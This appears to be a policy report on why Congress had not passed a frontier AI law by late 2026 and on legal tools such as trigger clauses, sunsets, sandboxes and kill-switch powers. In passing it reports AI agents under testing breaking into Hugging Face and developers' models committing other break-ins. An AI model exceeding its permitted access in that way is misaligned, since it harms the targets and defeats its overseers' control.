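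A better rule might start the clock when a developer first puts a model into wide internal use. But developers change their internal models constantly, and an office with $10 million a year could not test every version. Developers might instead report whenever a model passed an agreed level of ability in hacking or biology, and the government could choose which reports to follow up.

Until a law requires such reports, governments depend on developers to volunteer bad news, and the events of June may have made developers less likely to do so. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials and ended up delaying its public release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a developer that discovers dangerous biological abilities in its next model might now hesitate to tell the government, which would then lose time it needs to prepare defences.

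## The US Congress from 2023 to 2026

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Congress had been hearing warnings about frontier models for three years. At the beginning of December, it still had not passed a general law on them. A lack of warning cannot be the main reason for this, because members had attended forums, hearings and demonstrations, published two long reports and introduced dozens of bills.

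### The forums and the task force

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. Chuck Schumer, who then led the Senate's Democratic majority, thought ordinary hearings would not teach senators enough. Between September and December he held nine closed "AI Insight Forums", where executives, researchers and campaigners briefed senators. The senators who ran the forums published a report in May 2024. It recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, and left most new rules to the regular committees.

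In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) partly blame closed-door hearings for the lack of an AI law. They had asked Schumer in June 2023 to hold public hearings, and they argue that without them neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. Their complaint about the missing public record is fair, but it is a weak explanation for the lack of a law, since Altman's public hearing didn't lead to one either. Schumer blames Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

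In February 2024 the leaders of both parties in the House set up a task force on AI with 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Its report that December made 89 recommendations, most of which relied on existing agencies and small steps. By the end of January 2025, Republicans held both chambers and the presidency. For much of that year, Congress argued about whether to stop the states from regulating AI.

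Congress did pass some narrower measures. In 2025 it required websites to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. That year's defence bill contained rules on how the military assesses and uses AI.

### April to September 2026

On 16 April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on the website of Rep. Dave Min, who took part, describes a wide-ranging discussion. Members worried about civil servants giving sensitive data to chatbots, AI-generated pornography, military models that might refuse to fire, and energy use. Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put safeguards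 in place. Members of both parties were worried, but about different things, which makes it hard to agree on one bill.

In May Anthropic showed members of the House Homeland Security Committee how Mythos could find flaws in software, one of the first such demonstrations for Congress, according to ExecutiveGov. The committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing in June. In November House Republicans introduced four bills on AI and cyber defence. One would create a board that could investigate major cyber and AI incidents but not regulate. Another would bring AI specialists into the government's cyber defence agency.

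These proposals are sensible, but they came six months after the demonstration. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that models could handle would have more than doubled by then.

In July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. Days later, on 23 July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to be able to shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

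Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. It would set federal safety rules for companies that train frontier models. The bill was based on a draft they had published on 4 June, so the incident strengthened the case for it but did not inspire it.

After the summer break, warnings from inside the industry made the subject more urgent. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone. On 9 September, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass basic safety legislation. The next day, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and might introduce it the following week. Thune led the Senate majority and Cruz chaired the Commerce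 Committee, so they were well placed to get a vote.

On 16 September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to act on what they called "warning shots" (Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). They wrote that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills. Some House Democrats wanted the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson had said lawmakers could not rush AI legislation, and the House was due to leave that week to campaign.

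Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, sought unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced models. A single objection blocks such a request, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay.

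Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said the committee could no longer vote before the election. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Cruz objected the same day when Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act.

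Also that day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord said it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Johnson attended the White House meeting but promised no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

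### The election and the last weeks of the session

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result is weak evidence of how many voters wanted rules for frontier models. Data centres have more immediate local effects, and Hickok and Rotenberg report that voters favoured restricting them in 46 of 47 local ballot measures.

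On 19 November, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Seven of the 26 other founding members are Republicans (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). When a serious incident occurs, the caucus will bring together developers, experts and officials to brief members and their staff and suggest responses (Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus*, 2026).

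This could shorten the recognition stage of regulatory lag, since a briefing can take place within days. But a caucus is an informal group that cannot send a bill to the House floor or summon witnesses, so it will learn only what developers and officials agree to tell it. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The request is not binding, but these members will gain the power to issue subpoenas in January.

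Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined AI package in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go on without him.

Limits on selling AI chips to China had better prospects. A scandal over Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, had increased support for adding them to the annual defence bill, and both Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, were in favour. The Senate had also voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to take up a bill on energy permits that includes protections against the electricity costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Congress could therefore still act on AI in its last weeks, though mostly on chips and electricity.

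Pending bills will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The table shows where the main attempts stood.

| Measure | How far it got | Immediate obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | The House passed it; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 | Both parties objected to overriding the states |
| Eleven bills from the Trahan-Obernolte draft | The House Science Committee approved them in July 2026 | No floor vote by mid-September |
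| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Its authors disagree about changes |
| Kennedy's kill-switch bill | Request for immediate passage, 16 September | One Republican objected |
| Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune bill | Unpublished draft in September | The negotiators could not agree |
| Warner's safety bill | Request for immediate passage, 29 September | One Republican objected |

The two failed requests for unanimous consent are weak evidence about what most senators wanted. A leader can bring a contested bill to a vote, but that takes days of floor time and usually the support of 60 senators. Senators sometimes ask for unanimous consent knowing that someone will object, because it puts the objection on record.

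### Preemption

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has divided Congress more openly than any other part of AI policy. In 2025 Republican leaders proposed barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. They later cut this to five years and limited it to states that wanted certain federal broadband grants. The Senate still rejected the proposal almost unanimously (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). Many members objected to losing state laws on child safety and copyright.

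House leaders considered using the defence bill that autumn to try again to ban state AI laws. The bill passed in December without a ban, and Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state laws. Governors and members of both parties questioned the order's legal basis, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own outline for a national law, which exposed further divisions among Republicans, according to *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (Axios, 2026).

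The argument for preemption is stronger for frontier models than for most products. A developer trains a model once for the whole country, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman, argues that companies cannot survive under 50 different sets of rules. The argument against preemption is that states have acted while Congress has not. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, said Texas, Florida and Utah had been leading the effort to hold technology companies accountable, according to WVIA's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

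The Trahan-Obernolte draft tried to satisfy both sides. It would override state laws on how developers build models, but states could still regulate how people use AI. The override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. In return, the FRONTIER Act would create federal duties to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

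Much depends on whether the federal rule sets a ceiling or a floor for state laws. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York will give them 72 hours. If a federal law allowed five days, New Yorkers would lose their faster rule under a ceiling, but under a floor New York could keep its 72 hours and California's deadline would fall to five days. Trahan's rewritten bill sets a floor, since it would override only weaker state laws. That should win over more Democrats, but it removes much of what Republicans and many companies wanted from the bargain. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by December.

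Preemption therefore explains much of the FRONTIER Act's difficulty, but less about the other failures. Paul said he objected to Kennedy's bill because it was too broad and came too soon. Bills that had little to do with state AI laws had already failed in 2023 and 2024.

### Committees and the proposed select committee

Under House rules, each bill goes to the committees responsible for its subject. Trahan and Obernolte's draft was 269 pages long and covered research, cybersecurity, schools, job training and frontier models. As one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees, any of which could have delayed it. They split it up, and eleven bills got through the House Science Committee the following month. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce.

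The split worked at the committee stage, but none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, even though they were far less controversial than the safety rules. The majority party's leaders decide which bills get a vote, so they were a greater obstacle to these bills than the committees were.

Some Democrats want to put AI under a single select committee. Bill Foster and Ted Lieu are leading the effort in the House, where the committee would have subpoena power, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). In October Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined to rule out the committee. But in November several incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against it to protect their own authority.

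The Senate has the same dispute. John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, proposed a select committee there and withheld his endorsement in the party's leadership race while pressing both candidates for a plan on AI. Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December Democrats re-elected Schumer, who had not taken a position. Cruz told the Associated Press that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense".

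The idea has a good precedent. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the House and Senate set up temporary committees on space that could write legislation, and Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA the following July. Many later House select committees could only investigate and make recommendations. A committee of that kind could produce a much better public record on AI, but any bills it recommended would still need the approval of the committees now resisting the idea.

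Space was also a new subject in 1958, with few established interests to defend. AI already affects health care, banking, schools and defence, so a committee that dealt with all of it would take work from almost every existing committee. One limited to frontier models would take work from fewer of them and might be easier to create.

### Parties and companies

Opposition to frontier rules does not follow party lines neatly. Republicans sponsored or co-sponsored most of the leading bills in 2026, and a Republican blocked Kennedy's. The people who controlled the agenda were more united, and they could stop a bill if they kept it from reaching a vote. Johnson said that companies could slow down voluntarily, and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a hoax.

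Democrats also had a reason to wait, because in September they expected to win at least one chamber, which would let them write stronger bills in January. At the end of that month, Senate Democrats blocked a bill on data centres' energy costs that the House had passed by 417 votes to 3. It received 57 of the 60 votes it needed. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that the Democrats objected because the bill only asked state regulators to consider standards. Their criticism was accurate, but blocking the bill also denied Republicans an achievement a few weeks before the election.

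The industry's influence is harder to assess because companies wanted different things. ArcaMax reported that NetChoice, a technology trade group, broadly supported the Trahan-Obernolte draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". Leading the Future, an industry-backed political fund, spent millions in the 2026 elections. More than 50 campaign groups accused it of trying to derail regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported independent scrutiny of their work.

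In April, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) offered a cynical reading of such support: companies can propose sweeping policies that are unlikely to pass and later claim that they warned Washington. OpenAI's lobbying in September is some evidence against this, since it asked for action before the recess while the Senate was discussing a serious bill. The bill stalled anyway, so the most prominent developer's support was not enough. Which details OpenAI supported could still matter, because a company can favour a law in general and oppose every provision that would burden it heavily.

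The election removed one obstacle but left others. Senate Democrats will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoes a bill, overriding him will take a two-thirds majority in each chamber, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted. Even a large Democratic majority therefore cannot regulate frontier models unless Trump consents or many Republicans vote against him.

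### Expertise and the Office of Technology Assessment

In March 2023 Merve Hickok told the House Oversight Committee that the government lacked the expertise to manage the consequences of AI. Congress had closed its main source of independent technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, in September 1995. The office answered to a board of members from both parties and both chambers. It analysed a technology and set out policy options without choosing between them. Republicans cut its funding after winning Congress in 1994, partly to show that Congress could reduce its own spending. When it closed, it had roughly 140 permanent staff, cost about $22 million a year and had published about 750 studies.

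Congress never repealed the office's founding statute, so it could revive the office just by funding it. A House committee approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

Several other bodies do part of the work. The Government Accountability Office's science and technology team, set up in 2019, publishes long assessments and two-page summaries. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes briefings. TechCongress, a non-profit, places technologists in congressional offices as temporary staff. The new caucus also plans to introduce members to outside experts.

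Reviving the old office in its old form would not solve the timing problem. Its larger studies often took more than a year, and by then developers would have replaced the models studied. Permanent specialists could still help a committee within days, because they would already know which tests to trust and whom to call. Congress now often gets this help from the companies that build the models. Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos, for example, was useful, but Anthropic chose what to show.

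A lack of expertise does not explain why finished bills got no vote. Obernolte has a graduate degree in artificial intelligence and Foster is a physicist. Both understood the subject, but neither could put a bill on the House floor. Expertise might have helped more in answering objections. Paul's question about prescription software was really about how broadly the bill defined an advanced model. Specialists could have proposed a narrower definition before the bill reached the Senate floor, though it is unclear whether he would then have agreed.

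### Stories, expert information and what officials think

Better information helps only if legislators pay attention to it. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested what catches legislators' attention. They and The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, emailed more than 7,300 US state legislators, nearly all of those in the country.

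The Schiffs randomly assigned legislators to receive an email containing a story about AI, expert information, or, for comparison, a basic message about the organisation. They also varied whether the emails presented AI mainly as an ethical and social issue or as one of economic and technological competition. They then recorded whether each office clicked on links to further material and whether anyone registered for or attended a webinar on AI policy.

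Stories and expert information both increased engagement compared with the basic message, and by about the same amount. This is a little surprising for such a technical subject. Because the messages were randomly assigned, the legislators who received stories are unlikely to have been more interested in AI beforehand.

The experiment measured interest rather than legislation. Most offices did not click, and clicking carries no political risk, while a vote can lose a legislator donors or supporters. Staff rather than legislators may have opened many of the emails. The Schiffs also ran the experiment before ChatGPT's launch, when stories about AI were more novel than they are now. The experiment shows that a think tank can get some attention with a good story, but not that a story would have persuaded Johnson to schedule a vote.

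For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's launch. Many felt poorly informed and unprepared to make decisions about AI, but most supported government oversight. Democrats were more consistently in favour, though Republican support rose to a majority between the two surveys.

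The survey is only indirect evidence about Congress, because it is three years old and covers city and county officials, who do not write federal law. It suggests that officials can favour regulation without feeling that they understand the technology, and that Republican opinion can change within a year. The survey cannot show how much of that change ChatGPT caused.

### Focusing events and policy windows

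In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for an event that suddenly moves an issue up the agenda. By his definition, the event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, the harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition reasonably well. It was sudden and unusual, it harmed an identifiable company, and it suggested that agents could do worse. The definition's last condition fits AI incidents in general less well, because the developer often knows about them first. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models, the earliest from April.

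As the theory predicts, the incident attracted attention. Members cited it in new bills, and in September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions. But LaCasse reports that people close to the Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the talks. Oddly, one person's warning moved senators more than an actual attack. The warning may have been easier to understand, like the stories in the Schiffs' experiment. The timing also helped, since Coxon resigned just before Congress returned from its summer break, while the July incident came just before members left.

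The scandal over Grok's sexualised images of real women brought a faster response. On 13 January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of such images sue. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, link the vote to the scandal. The victims were easy to identify, the bill was narrow, and the Senate had already passed a version of it in 2024. Yet the House had not passed it by August, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

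John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain why attention is not enough. Kingdon interviewed people in Washington who worked on health and transport, and described three "streams" that develop largely independently: people come to see something as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood and the people in power change. A policy window is a short period when someone can join all three. It may open after a disaster or an election, or on a known date, such as when a law comes up for renewal. It closes when attention moves on, an attempt to act fails, or the people in power change.

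OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, borrowed the idea on 9 September when he wrote that the policy window was open "for now". In Kingdon's terms, the window seems to have been only partly open. Many in Congress recognised a problem and several proposals existed, but the Speaker and the president did not want a binding law. The politics were more favourable for the chip controls. The Nvidia scandal drew attention, members had already written bills, leaders of both parties supported them, and the defence bill had to pass.

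The summer's incidents may still lead to a law. Congress took about two years to legislate after the Grand Canyon collision, and again after the second 737 MAX crash. By the beginning of December, fewer than five months had passed since the Hugging Face incident. There is less reason to expect a law this time, though, because the earlier disasters killed hundreds of people and nobody died in the Hugging Face incident.

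Kingdon's theory also has a weakness as a guide for legislators, because one can always explain a bill's passage by saying the window was open and its failure by saying the politics were not ready. The theory is more useful for planning around dates known in advance. Democrats will take over the committees in January, while the 2026 incidents are still recent, and attention will probably turn to the presidential election well before November 2028. Members who want a frontier law have perhaps a year to find one that four Republican senators and Trump will accept.

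## Laws designed to act early or to change

If Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027, the law will mostly govern models that nobody has built yet. Since long before AI, legislators have often had to write rules for conditions they could not foresee. Some provisions let a rule start or change without another vote. Others make the legislature revisit a law on a set date, permit a supervised trial, or give officials emergency powers.

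### Trigger clauses

A trigger clause lets a legislature decide in advance which duties or powers will take effect once a stated, measurable condition is met. The EU's compute threshold is one example. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations in training a model, or of learning that it will. The strictest duties then apply unless the developer persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

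A US law of 1970, which has a much longer record, pays extra weeks of unemployment benefit in states where claims have risen far enough. Under its main trigger, at least 5% of insured workers must be claiming benefits over a 13-week period, and that rate must be at least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer well above its level in the previous two years. States risked losing the extra weeks while jobs were still scarce, so in December 2010 Congress temporarily let them use a three-year comparison instead.

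A trigger for AI regulation based on the speed of improvement could fail in the same way, because after three years of rapid gains a fourth such year would look normal. A trigger based on the level of ability avoids this problem.

IFP proposes triggers for AI systems that do research on their own successors. Experts would specify which kinds of this research are dangerous and at what level. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research or to spreading existing abilities. IFP thinks people who disagree about the future could still agree on a threshold. This is plausible, since someone who expects no company to reach the threshold gives up little by accepting it.

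But there may be no agreed measurement to use as a trigger. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed critique of OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, writes that researchers have no accepted way to measure either AI-driven self-improvement or loss of control. A legal duty to monitor something has no force if nobody can define it. Her objection is strong for those two dangers but weaker for hacking, where testers already have practical exercises. Those exercises have become too easy to show how far ahead the best models are, but a trigger only requires evidence that a model has passed a certain level.

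### Power to update a definition

A legislature can also let an agency change a definition without a new statute. The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's compute threshold, or add other measures such as test results. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to block the change, which either can extend by three more. This power doesn't guarantee that the rule will be updated. In 2026 the threshold was still 10^25, although it had started to become outdated within weeks of the Act coming into force.

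The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more encouraging case. Its members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a vote that binds all of them, without each country ratifying the change. They had done this six times by 2007. It helped that everyone agreed on the measure, tonnes of a named chemical. Adding a new chemical to the list still requires ratification.

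Khan gives a less successful American example. A 2022 law required companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents and left the details to an agency. Four years later there was no settled definition of a reportable incident.

Two 2026 bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would have federal agencies set or update definitions for AI. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* would have the Commerce Department set "capability or other thresholds" for which models are covered. Developers of those models would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, according to Capitol Releases. The *AI Kill Switch Act* contains its own definitions but would require the Department of Homeland Security to update them within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. That schedule would be very fast for an American agency, given that workplace safety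 standards took more than seven years on average.

US courts might also read such powers narrowly. For 40 years judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency that stretched an old definition to cover a new kind of model would risk having a court reject its reading.

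The ruling is less of a threat to these two bills because they explicitly let agencies write the definitions. The Court said in *Loper Bright* that Congress may let an agency define a term, in which case judges check whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. The Kill Switch Act also lists factors the department must consider, including a system's capabilities and the burden on small businesses, so a court can check whether it considered them. An agency would have a weaker case if it used its power for something Congress had apparently never considered, because since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorization for regulatory decisions of vast economic importance.

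Khan also worries about capture, because an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever understands the technology best, usually the companies it regulates. She wants public notice, a chance to comment and published reasons for every change to a binding rule. These steps would help, but they take months, which reduces the advantage of delegating. An agency could instead issue a temporary rule at once and consult the public while that rule is in force. The Civil Aeronautics Board did something similar in 1958 with its temporary rule for busy air routes.

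Independent expertise also protects against regulatory capture. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, more than eight times what it receives. That would be small compared with the cost of setting a threshold badly for an entire industry.

### Scheduled reviews

A review clause requires someone to re-examine a law by a certain date. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer are out of date. The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass another bill to make them. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have let a state agency change the bill's compute threshold by regulation from 2027.

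The Clean Air Act shows that a review deadline can achieve little on its own. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on major pollutants every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not tighten it until 2008, when it cut the limit to one-tenth of the old level after campaigners sued and a court ordered it to complete a review. The deadline still helped, because without it the campaigners would have had a much weaker case. A similar clause in an AI law would need to specify who can sue when a review is late.

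### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Without one, an outdated law stays in force until somebody finds the votes to repeal it.

The largest American trial began in 1976, when Colorado passed a law closing state agencies on fixed dates unless the legislature renewed them. Another 35 states adopted similar laws within a few years. Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the idea, found in a 1982 survey that the states had reviewed almost 1,500 agencies. They abolished about one in five, changed nearly one in three and renewed slightly fewer than half with little or no change. Many of the abolished agencies were small. Richard Kearney found in *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990) that 12 of the 36 states had since repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took so much time and money.

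These results suggest that expiry dates make legislatures reconsider earlier decisions, but the survey cannot show how many agencies the states would have changed without them. It also covers agencies such as licensing boards, and rules for a changing technology might need more revision.

Congress passed the Patriot Act in a crisis, six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and put expiry dates on 16 of its provisions. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the others let the government demand business records, and in 2013 the public learned that the NSA had used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The provision expired on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress passed a law that revived it but ended the bulk collection. The 2015 deadline seems to have led to change because the public had learned of the bulk collection by then, whereas the 2006 deadline mostly led to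 renewal.

A sunset can also end a law that most legislators want to keep. The ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) notes that the Trahan-Obernolte draft would renew the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about vulnerabilities. Congress let those protections lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 during a budget dispute. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Section 702, a major surveillance law, lapsed in June 2026 after repeated deadlocks. Agencies expected to continue under existing approvals until March 2027, which softened the effect. An AI testing law could include a similar grace period so that an unrelated dispute would not stop the tests.

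Which part of a law expires also affects who has to compromise. The Trahan-Obernolte draft would have ended its override of state laws after three years. Companies that wanted to keep the override would have needed to win a new vote, while states could have waited. If the federal safety duties expired instead, their supporters would need to win the vote. Khan warns of a related problem when a law takes effect, because Congress could override state rules immediately while the federal tests and standards meant to replace them might take years to develop. Delaying the override until the tests exist would avoid that gap.

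### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company offers a new product under relaxed rules, usually to a limited number of customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened an influential one for financial companies in 2016. The regulator gave some firms temporary authorization with limits on what they could sell, and could require them to be able to compensate customers.

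The authority itself reviewed the first two rounds in 2017. It had received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 firms had run tests. About 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first round were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had attracted investment during or after their test. These figures are weak evidence of the sandbox's effect, because the authority had picked promising firms.

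*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem by using differences in when firms entered the sandbox. After entering, firms raised 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any increased by half. They were also more likely to survive. The researchers attribute this partly to investors knowing more about a firm that a regulator had examined. The results are good evidence that the sandbox helped young companies, but they don't show whether customers were safer or whether the authority wrote better rules afterward.

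The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have an AI sandbox. A company testing a system there cannot be fined for breaking the Act if it follows the supervisor's guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for any damage. A sandbox seems useful for a hiring program or a medical tool, where a few hundred cases can reveal a lot about the rest. It is much less useful for a frontier model's most dangerous abilities. Limiting a trial to a thousand users does little if one of them can use the model to attack a hospital. Gans's model also suggests that a small trial may miss harms that appear only with wide use.

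### Standby powers

A standby power is one that the legislature enacts in advance for use only in a defined emergency. In theory it can be very valuable, because society can adopt a technology early if the government can stop it quickly. Without one, officials may have to improvise with a power meant for something else, as the Commerce Department did when it placed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

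Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in both chambers, without the president's signature. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling made such votes ineffective, so Congress now needs either the president's consent or a two-thirds majority to override a veto. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than 45 years later.

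Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared emergency provisions in national constitutions in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022). They found that human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. To their surprise, natural disasters of similar severity also killed more people where the provisions gave the executive more power. Their preferred explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. Countries differ in many other ways, so the study doesn't prove that the provisions caused the deaths, but it doesn't support the idea that broader powers produce better responses.

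Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 has much tighter limits. Emergency regulations end after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers did not use the Act even during the covid-19 pandemic, relying instead on public health law and a new statute that Parliament passed within a week. Strict limits may therefore lead officials to use other powers, in which case the limits protect nobody unless the legislature rules out those powers too.

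The Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a standby power over AI systems. If the secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred, the department could order a proportionate response, from suspending certain users to shutting a system down. The secretary would have to consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, and report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court.

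These are real protections, but the order has no end date and stays in force while the department reconsiders. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the company's request fails. Court review can also be slow. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency law did not authorize President Trump's tariffs, about a year after he imposed the first of them. An AI model might be obsolete after that long. An order that expired after 30 days unless a judge extended it would be harder to abuse and would still let officials act on the first day.

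### What happens when the government is late

The American AI Security Act would let the NSA examine certain AI models before release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training and safety tests, before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release. MeriTalk reports, however, that the developer could release the model anyway if the government did not finish in time.

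Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A bill to create an AI Safety Board sets a 45-day period.

Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which it showed privately to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

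| Proposal | What starts the process | Who decides | If the government is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | Secretary of Homeland Security, with court review afterward | The system keeps running until an order, but the order stands during an appeal |
| American AI Security Act | A planned release or substantial modification | NSA | The developer may release the model |
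| OpenAI's blueprint | A planned release | CAISI evaluates but cannot block | The developer may release the model |
| Anthropic's draft | A finding of imminent, listed risk | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The model stays available until the judge acts |

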